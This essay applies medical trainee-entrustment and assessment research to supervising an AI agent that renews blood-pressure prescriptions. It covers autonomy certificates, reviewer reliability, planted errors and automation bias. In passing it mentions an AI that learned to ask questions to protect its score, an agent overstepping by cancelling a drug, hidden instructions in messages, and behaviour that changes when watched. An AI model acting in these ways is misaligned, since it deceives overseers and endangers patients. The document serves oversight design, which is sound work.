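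Capability was the main condition for trust, and supervisors judged it by the trainee's reputation, confidence and year of training as well as by watching her. Most of the studies used interviews, so they show what supervisors value but not whether trainees with these qualities harm fewer patients. Ten Cate and Chen selected the studies they considered most influential, and ten Cate had worked on some of them. They advise supervisors to keep the five qualities in mind while making an overall judgement, because a rating form might reduce the qualities to boxes to tick.

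An assessor could test some of these qualities more thoroughly in an AI agent than a supervisor can in a resident. The assessor can give the agent the same case a hundred times to see whether it responds consistently, and can include patients it should refer. Humility is harder to interpret. Residents sometimes avoid asking for help because they feel ashamed or do not want to burden a supervisor. An agent's requests for help depend on its training and instructions. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to ask questions because asking protected its score.

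Agency is the hardest to transfer. Ten Cate and Chen include acting on a need outside one's strict responsibilities, because patients can get lost when every specialist refers them to another. An agent with permission only to renew blood-pressure drugs might notice that a patient's painkiller is dangerous with her blood-pressure drug. Cancelling the painkiller might be admirable initiative in a resident, but it would be a serious breach by the agent. The clinic would want the agent to alert a clinician instead.

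### Deciding whether to trust an AI tool

In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) apply entrustment to AI tools in medical education, such as software that screens applications to medical school. They propose judging a tool for a defined task on its ability (performing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). Educators would then use a scale designed for AI to decide the tool's role, and would identify the risks and ways to reduce them.

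An admissions office could judge a screening tool's ability by comparing its choices with those of experienced assessors. It could judge integrity by checking whether the developer discloses the tool's sources and known biases, and benevolence by testing whether the tool treats similar applicants fairly. *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education* quotes Gin and colleagues, who say the decision also depends on the context, the user's accountability and the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users.

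When applied to an AI tool, benevolence changes meaning from good intentions to alignment with ethical principles. The chapter on trust by Gin and colleagues distinguishes trust from a bet by the assessor's belief that the trainee has good intentions. A tool can align with ethical principles without having intentions, so an assessor who finds such alignment in its output is still betting on the tool rather than trusting it.

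Some of the trust may belong to the organisations around an AI system rather than to the system itself. Roger Mayer, whose definition of trust medical educators borrowed, has applied the same three characteristics to AI. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer argue that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness without also considering the organisations that use it. A hospital would therefore have reason to ask whether the vendor reports faults promptly, as well as how the tool performs.

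*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on this framework but starts from the consequences of an unsupervised error. Formatting low-stakes teaching material is at level 1 of its scale. Helping a competency committee to summarise evidence about trainees is at level 5 and requires local testing, an audit trail and a way to appeal. Even at this level, a person makes the decision. Unreviewed decisions about admission or grading are at level 0, meaning that schools should not delegate them to AI. A task's place on this scale depends on its consequences, whereas a resident moves up the medical scale as she improves at an activity.

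Patil and colleagues also describe where the comparison with trainees fails. They write that, unlike a trainee, an AI system neither learns from correction nor is morally accountable for what it does, and that it may get worse without warning after an update. Their claim about learning is too broad, because an agent with a memory can store a correction. But storing a correction does not make the agent answerable to a patient, so its task description has to name a person who is.

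### Autonomy levels and certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as something the developer chooses. A capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day can have a lot.

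To show this, they imagine an agent that helps write a report on the economic effects of generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for summaries or search terms. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads the project and asks the user for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent stops only when it cannot proceed or needs permission for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the agent's log and switch it off but cannot redirect it.

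Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent stays within that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a minor change.

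| | Medical scale | Gin and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what receives permission | A trainee, for one activity | An AI tool, for one educational task | An agent with a given specification, in a given environment |
| What the levels describe | How close the supervisor is | The AI's role in the task | The user's role, from operator to observer |
| Basis for the decision | Observed work and a judgement about future behaviour | Ability, integrity and benevolence, judged in context | The developer's design and tests of how much help the agent needs |
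| Who decides | A supervisor or committee | Educators | The developer chooses a level and an outside body certifies it |

Levels with the same number on the two scales are not equivalent. A level 5 resident takes responsibility for juniors, while the user of a level 5 agent can do nothing except shut it down. An agent that waits for a doctor to sign each prescription is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it is more closely controlled than a level 4 resident, who signs her own prescriptions.

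Their definition of a user as whoever makes the initial request causes a bigger problem in medicine, because for a prescription renewal that may be the patient. An agent that asked patients to approve every step would have an approver, even if no clinician ever saw its work. A certificate for a clinical agent would have to specify who approves its steps and what qualifications they need.

Feng and colleagues suggest using an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level. The assessor sets a threshold for the share of tasks the agent must complete, and first lets it work alone. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the assessor provides approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it reaches the threshold. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not how bad its failures are. With a threshold of 95 percent, an agent could pass on its own and still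 make a dangerous mistake in every task it fails. Assessors also need a second test to check whether the agent stops for approval when it could finish without approval.

### An agent that renews blood-pressure prescriptions

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to renew prescriptions for patients who already take blood-pressure medicine. The table applies the eight parts to this task. Its entries are examples, and the clinic's physicians would have to set the clinical limits.

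| Part | Description for the agent | Compared with a resident's description |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Renewing blood-pressure prescriptions | The same |
| Specification and limits | Check the request, recent blood pressure, kidney and potassium results, other medicines and new symptoms. Then renew the same drug at the same dose, or refer the patient. Exclude children, pregnant patients, dose changes and anyone with missing results. | The clinical content carries over. Add the configuration, the clinic and the actions that the software blocks. |
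| Risks | Falls from low blood pressure, harm to a foetus, undetected kidney trouble, or a stroke after a gap in treatment | The harms carry over. Add one error repeated across many patients, and hidden instructions in a message. |
| Competency domains | Medical knowledge, communication, professionalism | The headings carry over, but each needs its own tests. |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Knows the rules for each listed drug, refers doubtful cases and reports its own errors. This configuration has handled reviewed cases. | Replace rotations and examinations with tests of this configuration. |
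| Evidence | Reviewed renewals for each drug and patient group, planted cases that require referral, and reports from pharmacists and patients | Review of results carries over. Add repeated runs of the same case. |
| Level and stage | Level 2: a clinician approves each renewal. Level 3: the agent renews while a clinician is on call. Level 4: a clinician checks a sample later. | Replace years of training with evidence about the configuration. |
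| Expiry | On a set date, or earlier if the configuration or the patients change | Replace lack of practice with change as the main trigger. |

The task begins when a request arrives and ends when the pharmacy has the prescription or a clinician has accepted the referral. Acceptance is required because an agent that sends a message nobody reads has not handed over the patient. A training programme could assume that a resident would phone again if nobody replied, but the clinic has to specify how long the agent waits and whom it contacts next.

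Ordinary software can enforce many of the limits. It can reject a request from a 16-year-old or one without a recent potassium result, whatever the language model recommends. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, recommend a core of fixed clinical rules for this reason, with an AI assistant to check the context around it. Their affiliations include the company healthPrecision, but the argument does not depend on its product. A rule behaves the same way after the vendor replaces the model, so the clinic has fewer things to retest.

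The most important information may not be in a form that a rule can be applied to. A patient might write that she feels lightheaded when she gets up, which could mean that her dose is now too high. *AI-PACE*, a framework for teaching medical students about AI, warns that language models summarise well but struggle to extract qualitative meaning from patients' narratives. The evidence for the agent should therefore include messages like hers, which describe a warning sign in everyday language without mentioning side effects.

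The supervision levels also need to be defined more carefully than they are in the table. At level 2, a clinician reviews each decision before it takes effect (prospective review). By ten Cate and Taylor's rough test, the clinic has not yet entrusted the agent with renewals, because someone always checks them again. But a clinician with 80 requests waiting may approve them while barely looking at them, and Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping. The agent would then be working almost alone while the certificate still described close supervision. So the description should state what the clinician must look at before approving a renewal.

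At level 4, the clinician reviews decisions after they have taken effect. This can reveal a pattern of errors, but by then the first patients may already have taken the wrong medicine. At level 5, the system would supervise other agents. There is no obvious reason to plan for this, and it is different work with its own risks that would need a separate description.

### Does skill carry over to similar tasks?

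No committee can observe a resident with every kind of patient. Ten Cate and Taylor tell programmes to take a representative sample and look for consistent performance, which makes sense only if skill with some patients predicts skill with others. They also want hospitals to recognise permission granted by other hospitals where the settings are comparable, but they accept that this has limits. For example, an obstetrics resident permitted to handle complex deliveries in a general hospital may need supervision again at a referral centre, where nearly all the patients are complicated.

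This assumption looks weaker for AI. Patil and colleagues warn that a model can pass examination questions and still fail with a local protocol or an incomplete history. They cite a pilot study in which AI did well on rule-based and reflective assessments but, on some health information management tasks, struggled with technical accuracy and applying knowledge in context. A teacher might expect a student who reflects well on a subject to apply it fairly well too, but would have to test a language model on both.

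However, a pilot study in education cannot show how performance transfers between two blood-pressure drugs, and neither source measures whether trainees would have been more consistent on the same tasks. An assessor could test this by giving residents and an agent the same cases for several drugs, then comparing how well each one's results on the first drug predicted its results on the rest. Until then, a clinic has good reason to test each drug group separately, but it cannot say how much less an AI's skill transfers than a resident's.

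One reply is that a narrow task makes transfer less important. If the agent can only renew listed drugs at an unchanged dose, not knowing how to treat cancer will not lead it to hurt anyone. Feng and colleagues argue that even a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple tasks with clear boundaries. This is a strong reason to block dose changes in software, since the block works even when the agent's judgement fails.

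A narrow task can still involve difficult patients. Zabolotnii and colleagues note that a system with acceptable average quality may be dangerous if its worst errors fall on high-risk cases. Most renewals might be routine, so an agent could score well overall by renewing everything, even though the few patients with failing kidneys account for most of the possible harm. A narrow task also does little to limit how many people a mistake affects, because the agent may repeat it with every patient who has the same condition.

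A clinic could divide the work further and certify the agent for one drug at a time. It would then know more about each permission, but it would need enough difficult cases to test every drug. It also could not divide the work indefinitely. Reading a potassium result is easy to test, but the result is useful only if the agent combines it with the patient's medicines and symptoms and then makes the right decision about the renewal.

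## How supervisors judge performance at work

Clinicians have to judge an agent's work whether the clinic certifies it for one drug or for twenty, and they can judge it badly. Medical educators have studied this problem in workplace-based assessment, where supervisors judge trainees on their work with real patients instead of in an examination. Much of the error they found comes from the assessor, who may make the same errors when reviewing an AI agent.

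### What assessors record

Until the early 2000s, Britain's three Royal Colleges of Physicians had approved no method for assessing doctors training as medical specialists. Hospitals used their own forms, and each trainee's annual review was largely informal. Wilkinson, Crossley and colleagues tested three methods on 230 trainees in 58 hospitals (*Implementing workplace-based assessment across the medical specialties in the United Kingdom*, 2008).

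In the mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), an assessor watches a trainee with a patient, scores skills such as history taking and examination on a form, and gives feedback straight away. The exercise took 25 minutes on average. In direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS), the assessor watches a whole procedure, such as a kidney biopsy. Multi-source feedback covers behaviour over a longer period. Doctors, nurses, other health professionals and clerical staff each spend about six minutes filling in a form about the trainee, and the supervisor gives the trainee a summary that doesn't show who wrote what.

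In a fourth method, the entrustment rating, supervisors judge how much supervision the trainee needs. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, Basehore, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed 4,217 forms on 353 medical students. Supervisors had rated the students' skills and how far they would trust each student with the same skill at the next patient encounter.

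Students with higher average skill scores also received more trust, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.77. Since the same supervisor filled in both parts of the form, a good general impression could have raised both ratings. The two scales agreed best at the extremes. In the middle, supervisors could trust students equally but rate their skill quite differently. For example, supervisors would still double-check some students' written notes in full, yet they rated 41 percent of these students as advanced or nearly advanced at writing them.

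All of these methods depend on what happens while someone is watching. Schmelter, März and colleagues (2018), in *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, filmed seven hospital teams as each saw two patients played by actors. Two raters worked through a checklist of 25 activities and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.73 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But neither rater saw anyone manage a difficult situation in any of the 14 videos, because neither case included a crisis. An assessor who watches a prescribing agent handle a week of routine renewals may never see it deal with a patient whose kidneys are failing.

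### How much of a score comes from the assessor

A trainee may score highly because she is good at the work, or because she had an easy patient, a generous assessor, or an assessor who thinks unusually well of her. Generalisability theory is a statistical method for separating these explanations. It divides the variation in scores into a share from real differences between trainees and shares from other sources.

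Call the trainees' share T. Call the assessors' share A, which includes both their general strictness and their consistent preferences for particular trainees. Call the remainder E, most of which reflects differences from one case to the next. If n assessors each observe a trainee k times, the reliability of her average score is

T / (T + A/n + E/(n × k)).

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and educators generally want at least 0.70 for decisions during training.

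Siau, Crossley and colleagues (2019), in *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy*, applied the method to 10,086 observations of 987 people learning to inspect the stomach with a flexible camera. T was 31 percent, A was 26 percent and E was 43 percent, so a single observation had a reliability of 0.31. Reliability reached 0.70 with three assessors who each watched three procedures, but only 0.69 with two assessors who each watched twenty. More observations by the same assessor reduce the effect of easy and hard cases, but not the effect of the assessor's strictness. With one assessor, the formula gives a maximum reliability of 0.54, however many procedures the assessor watches.

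Only 119 of the 987 trainees had three assessors with three observations each. Many more forms from the same one or two people would not have made most trainees' scores reliable enough.

The assessor mattered even more in the British mini-CEX, accounting for 57 percent of the variation in scores, while the trainee accounted for 15 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended at least eight assessors who each watch two encounters. For procedures they recommended three assessors who each make two observations, and for multi-source feedback, 12 raters. Trainees in the study averaged about five mini-CEX assessments each, and many completed none, mainly for lack of time.

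For comparison, *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 entrustment ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat surgery residents in Taiwan. The table shows the percentage of variation that came from each source in each study.

| Method | Differences between trainees | Assessor's general strictness | Assessor's view of a particular trainee | Everything else |
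|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-CEX, UK | 15 | 21 | 36 | 28 |
| Procedures in several specialties, UK | 36 | 33 | 14 | 17 |
| Gastroscopy, UK | 31 | 8 | 18 | 43 |
| Multi-source feedback, UK | 23 | 42 | 35, including everything else | – |
| Entrustment ratings, Taiwan | 27 | 11 | 10 | 52 |

In Taiwan, "everything else" includes differences between activities and between workplaces such as the clinic and the operating room. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how reliable a resident's record would be with different mixtures of evidence. Their measure also counts an assessor's strictness as error, which is appropriate when a committee compares residents with a fixed standard. Ten observations by three assessors gave a reliability of 0.65. Twenty observations by five assessors, covering five activities in three workplaces, gave 0.76, and 30 observations by six assessors, covering six activities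 in four workplaces, gave 0.80. Gains beyond that were small, with a record of 87 observations, the median in Taiwan, reaching 0.87.

Other estimates differ widely. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* describes a Swiss study which found that 12 assessments could exceed a reliability of 0.70. *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, a review, cites research in which ten mini-CEX forms reached only 0.4 and it took 50 to reach 0.8. One reason is that reliability depends on how much the trainees differ. The Taiwanese study included residents at every stage of a four-and-a-half-year training programme, and it is easier to tell a beginner from someone about to graduate than to tell two classmates apart.

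The Taiwanese figures also describe a resident's readiness across the whole specialty, but a summative decision concerns one activity. A resident with 30 good observations may have only two or three for that activity. Chen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a standard for any single activity.

### Asking a better question

Changing the question on the form can reduce the number of observations needed for a reliable score. Anaesthetists decide every day whether they can leave a trainee alone in the operating theatre. In *Can I leave the theatre?* (Weller, Misur and colleagues, 2014), supervisors recorded that decision on 338 mini-CEX forms alongside the usual scores. These supervision scores were much more reliable than conventional scores had been in earlier studies. They also identified trainees performing below expectations, whom lenient assessors had tended to miss.

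The scores became even more reliable when the researchers allowed for case difficulty. In *Making robust assessments of specialist trainees' workplace performance*, Weller, Castanelli and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis with 7,808 forms from Australia and New Zealand. After a similar adjustment for the supervision trainees normally need at each stage, nine assessments were enough for a reliability above 0.8. Three percent of trainees had average scores below the expected standard.

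Without such an adjustment, difficult cases can distort scores in either direction. In the British study, assessors gave higher mini-CEX scores for complex cases than for simple ones, apparently because they overcompensated for the difficulty. In Taiwan, supervisors gave lower entrustment ratings for complex cases. A clinic that reviews an AI agent should also record the difficulty of each case. Otherwise, the agent's results could improve simply because it received easier patients.

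If one physician at the clinic approves all of an agent's renewals, even a thousand approvals reflect only that physician's standards and opinion of the agent. The clinic would learn more by dividing the same reviews among several clinicians.

The clinic could also have several people judge the same piece of work, which the Taiwanese programmes did not do. A resident's consultation happens once, usually in front of one supervisor, but an agent's decision leaves a complete record that the clinic can show to five clinicians who do not know each other's opinions. If four approve a renewal and one rejects it, the clinic can find out whether the fifth is too strict or has noticed something the others missed. An agent might also complete 30 renewals in a morning, so collecting enough evidence before the next update depends mostly on finding enough reviewers.

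### Why weak trainees pass

Some assessors recognise poor work and still record it as satisfactory, which medical educators call failure to fail. Rudland and Rennie (2022), in *Failure to fail*, describe it as an unwillingness or unpreparedness to report that a trainee's performance is unsatisfactory. They discuss a study by Swails and colleagues, which found that junior teachers gave low evaluations less often than senior ones and that low evaluations became rarer over 15 years. They point out that better teaching and earlier feedback may have helped more students to improve. We therefore can't tell from the number of low evaluations alone whether students improved or teachers became more lenient.

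One well-documented cause is that people dislike delivering bad news. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from keeping "mum about unpleasant messages". *'Failure to fail'* (Mak‐van der Vossen, 2018) suggests that understanding it could improve assessment. *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* (Scarff, Bearman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of supervisors of trainee dermatologists in Australasia about this discomfort. It notes that some supervisors feel unable to give their true judgement of a trainee.

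*Exploring trainer and trainee emotional talk in narratives about workplace-based feedback processes* describes a trainer, Jennifer, who discussed a case of heart failure with a junior doctor. The junior doctor was poorly prepared, but she wanted to be a surgeon and would soon move to another post. Jennifer rated her as satisfactory because "it wasn't a disaster" and nothing had been dangerous. By then Jennifer was judging whether the trainee had come close to hurting anyone, rather than whether she could manage heart failure. The next supervisor would see the satisfactory rating and might well give the trainee more independence.

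Institutions also contribute to the passing of underperforming students. *Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students* reports a survey of 33 teachers in Pakistan, 85 percent of whom said that students who performed poorly could still pass. They blamed institutional uncertainty (39 percent), social pressure (27 percent) and pity (12 percent). The researchers recruited teachers through WhatsApp groups, so the percentages may not be typical. Taylor and Hambridge (2026), in *Assessors' Perspectives on the Failure to Fail Underperforming Nursing Students*, review similar difficulties in nursing and warn of the consequences for the safety of patients and staff.

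The choice of assessors can raise scores even if every assessor is honest. In the British study, trainees chose their own assessors for multi-source feedback. Clerical staff gave an average score of 8.14, while consultants, the most senior doctors, gave 7.57. A trainee could therefore raise her average by asking fewer consultants, although the researchers tried to prevent this by requiring assessors from several groups.

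Reviewers may approve an AI agent's decisions too readily, even though they are unlikely to pity the agent and do not have to face it after a bad report. Approving a decision may take one click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation and redoing the work. Managers who bought the agent may also want favorable reviews. A clinic could reduce both pressures by making rejection as quick as approval, with the explanation to follow, and by keeping those managers out of the reviews.

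### Do the ratings predict anything?

Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers have compared ratings of residents with what happened to their patients later. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, JAMA, 2024), the largest of these studies, covers 6,898 new hospital physicians who treated older Americans during 455,120 hospital stays. It uses each physician's Milestone ratings from the end of residency and score on the specialty board's certification examination.

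Patients whose physicians had scored in the top quarter on the examination were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients of physicians in the bottom quarter (95 percent confidence interval, 3.1 to 13.0 percent), and 9.3 percent less likely to return to hospital in that time. These are relative differences. About 35 patients in every thousand died within a week, so the 8.0 percent difference means roughly three fewer deaths per thousand stays. At 30 days the difference in deaths was smaller, at 3.5 percent, and readmissions did not clearly differ.

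The Milestone ratings predicted none of these outcomes. The seven-day death rate was 2.7 percent higher for patients of highly rated physicians than for patients of physicians with low ratings (confidence interval 5.2 percent lower to 10.6 percent higher). The study might therefore have missed a small benefit from high ratings, but probably not one as large as the examination's. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which should measure much the same thing as the examination, did not predict any of the outcomes. Since knowledge clearly mattered, this suggests that the problem is how programmes produce the ratings.

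The study compared physicians within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients, but it was observational, so physicians with high scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The lead author works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sells the examination. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), he argues that a good standardised examination can give more meaningful feedback than even well-constructed subjective judgements. The study made one comparison with one kind of rating, which is not enough to support so broad a claim.

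Ratings of trainee surgeons have a mixed record of predicting how their patients fare. Kendrick and colleagues (2023) compared the ratings of 701 general surgery residents with the results of 12,400 high-risk operations they performed in their first two years of practice. Surgeons rated proficient by their programmes had complications in 23 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for those rated not yet proficient. Five percent of patients died in each group. Ratings of technical performance did not predict outcomes any better.

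Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, did find a link between surgeons' training ratings and major complications. They studied 327 vascular surgeons and 4,213 repairs of the aorta, the body's largest artery, using only the ratings that experts considered relevant to the operation. In programmes that gave low ratings on average, a surgeon rated one point higher had half the odds of a major complication (odds ratio 0.50, confidence interval 0.26 to 0.95). They found no significant link in programmes with higher average ratings.

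Smith and colleagues suggest that the stricter programmes may have used more of the scale. If nearly everyone gets a 4, the rating does little to distinguish one trainee from another, so leniency may partly explain why ratings have a disappointing record. But the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it comes from fewer than half of the surgeons who graduated, with a median of eight operations each, and some of the researchers work for ACGME, which created the Milestones.

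Ratings of behaviour have better predicted how patients experience their care. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) linked the ratings of 1,349 primary care doctors to 87,885 patient surveys. Doctors with higher ratings for communication received the best possible overall score from 83.2 percent of patients, compared with 79.7 percent for doctors with lower ratings. The researchers used ratings from six months before graduation, partly because final ratings tend to be more lenient. Programme directors may treat level 4, which ACGME recommends as a goal, as a requirement for graduation.

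All of these studies include only doctors who finished training, so they cannot measure the harm that programmes prevented by holding back or dismissing their weakest residents. Assessment at work might help identify a few people who should not practise, even if it ranks everyone else poorly.

### What old complaints reveal

Written comments may be more informative than scores. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors disciplined by American state boards with 469 whom no board had disciplined. All had attended one of three medical schools. Researchers searched their old student files for criticism of behaviour without knowing who had been disciplined.

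The files of 39 percent of the disciplined doctors contained records of unprofessional behaviour, compared with 19 percent of the others. After adjustment for grades and other factors, students with such records had three times the odds of later discipline (confidence interval, 1.9 to 4.8). The strongest predictor was repeated irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinics or a failure to follow up on patient care. Students who showed it had 8.5 times the odds, but there were only 24 of them, so the confidence interval is wide (1.8 to 40.1). Students who resisted criticism and did not improve had about three times the odds.

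The researchers estimated that unprofessional behaviour accounted for 26 percent of the risk of discipline, compared with 7 percent for poor grades in the first two years and 1 percent for low scores on the admission test. The difference is partly because boards mostly discipline doctors for misconduct, so the study compared earlier misconduct with later misconduct. The files are also a poor basis for rejecting an individual student, because one in five doctors with no disciplinary record had similar criticism in their files.

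Together, the studies support an examination for knowledge and a written record for conduct. An examination gives everyone comparable questions, and the result does not depend on whether a supervisor likes the candidate. But it cannot show whether a doctor follows up a test result on a Friday evening, so a programme also needs people who work with her to write down what they saw.

Neither finding transfers easily to an AI agent. Doctors who know more medicine may also be better at other parts of the job, so their examination scores may predict more than knowledge. That link is less dependable in a language model, which is a problem for any AI licensing examination. A clinic could keep a log of an agent's lapses, such as referrals it failed to follow up, much as the medical schools kept comments on students. Irresponsibility persisted for decades in the doctors, but an agent's may not outlast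 the next update, so each log entry should record the agent's configuration at the time.

### When clinicians review AI

Supervisors of AI also face automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with too little checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

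The physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Nobody had to follow the advice, and the physicians could consult other sources. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. The course did not prevent the wrong advice from lowering scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

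*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the researchers measured a 7 percent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

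The pathologists had the advantage of committing to an answer before they saw the machine's. A clinician who reviews prescriptions usually opens a renewal that the agent has already prepared, and so has no earlier judgement of their own to defend. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial had wrong advice, but an agent in use should make far fewer errors, so a reviewer who has just approved 200 good renewals may not expect a bad one.

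Long reliance on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In the three months before, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients.

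The six-point fall is worrying because every missed adenoma is a missed chance to prevent a cancer. But the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and so may the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the highlighting, which would be easier to reverse.

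Either explanation is a reason for a clinic that uses a prescribing agent to have clinicians handle some renewals without it. Doing so would keep the clinicians in practice, and their decisions would provide an independent standard for judging the agent.

### Telling a good agent from an inattentive reviewer

Suppose that a clinician at each of two clinics reviews 1,000 renewals made by an AI agent and corrects nine. Both clinics can report an agreement rate of 99.1 percent, which is the share of the agent's decisions that the reviewer agreed with. But the agent made ten mistakes at the first clinic and 90 at the second. Each reviewer caught nine, so one bad renewal reached a patient at the first clinic and 81 did at the second.

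The number of corrections is roughly the number of errors multiplied by the share that the reviewer catches. A clinic that knows only the number of corrections cannot work out how many errors there were or what share was caught. A high agreement rate in Utah's AI prescribing pilots could likewise mean that the AI makes few errors or that reviewers miss many of them. If the rate rises, the agent may be improving or the reviewer may be getting tired.

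An independent second review can separate the two. A second clinician decides how to handle the request using the patient's record, without seeing the agent's decision or the first reviewer's opinion. At the second clinic, this clinician might find 60 of the agent's mistakes, six of which the first reviewer had caught. The first reviewer therefore seems to catch about 10 percent of mistakes. Dividing the nine corrections by 10 percent gives an estimate of 90 mistakes in all, including some that neither clinician found. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many in the second catch were also in the first.

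The estimate assumes that the two clinicians miss different mistakes. If both overlook the same subtle drug interaction, the estimate will be too low. The second clinician therefore must not see the agent's decision, which could mislead both in the same way. Clinicians also disagree about good care, as the mini-CEX results show, so a third person should decide whether each disagreement reflects a mistake by the agent.

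Second reviews take as much time as the agent was supposed to save, so most clinics would do them only for a sample. If the agent makes a mistake in one renewal out of a hundred, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes. Reviewing a larger share of the risky cases, such as renewals for patients with poor kidney function, would be more efficient, as long as the clinic corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate.

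The other method is to plant errors. The clinic adds renewals it knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Of 50 planted errors, the careful reviewer at the first clinic would probably catch about 45 and the inattentive one about five.

This takes less work than a second review, but the results are rough. A reviewer who catches five out of 50 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from 4 to 21 percent. The nine corrections at the second clinic would then correspond to between about 40 and 200 mistakes by the agent. That range is too wide to certify the agent, but it is enough to show that the reviewer is not protecting patients.

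Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the agent makes. Any reviewer might notice that a pregnant patient is getting a blood-pressure drug that doctors avoid in pregnancy, but still miss a patient's remark that she feels lightheaded when she stands up. The clinic can take realistic examples from mistakes that second reviewers have found. It should keep planted errors rare, because a reviewer who meets one in every 20 renewals will expect them and look harder than usual. The software has to stop every planted renewal, including those the reviewer approves, before it reaches a pharmacy.

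Reviewers should know that the clinic plants errors, but not when. If they believe a missed error will count against them, they may reject good renewals to be safe, and patients could run out of medicine. The clinic should therefore also count how many good renewals each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer could catch all 50 planted errors by rejecting half the queue and still be no better a judge of the agent than one who approves everything.

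## Behaviour when watched and when unwatched

A clinic that plants errors to test its reviewers doesn't tell them when, because people check more carefully when they expect a test. Residents do too. This is a problem for entrustment, because a supervisor watches a resident treat some patients and then has to assume the resident will treat the next one the same way unsupervised.

### Cleaning hands

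Hand hygiene shows how far this assumption can fail. Nearly all hospital staff can clean their hands and know when they should, so a difference between watched and unwatched staff has little to do with ability.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a four-year study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Infrared counters in two rooms detected when staff should have cleaned their hands and whether they did. During one period when human observers were present, they recorded compliance of 64.7 percent and the counters recorded 70.6 percent. When no observer was present, the counters recorded 40.3 percent over 26,421 occasions. Both counter figures came from the same kind of counter, so faulty counting can't explain the 30-point drop. But the counters also ran through the night, when staff may behave differently for reasons unrelated to observers.

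The gap varies between studies. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites differences of 7 to 16 percentage points between open and hidden observation before 2009. The differences grew to 30 to 34 points after a list of five moments for cleaning hands became standard that year, perhaps because staff had learned exactly what observers were counting. The paper also cites a study by Hagel and colleagues in which electronic dispensers recorded 21 uses an hour when staff were observed and 8 when they were not.

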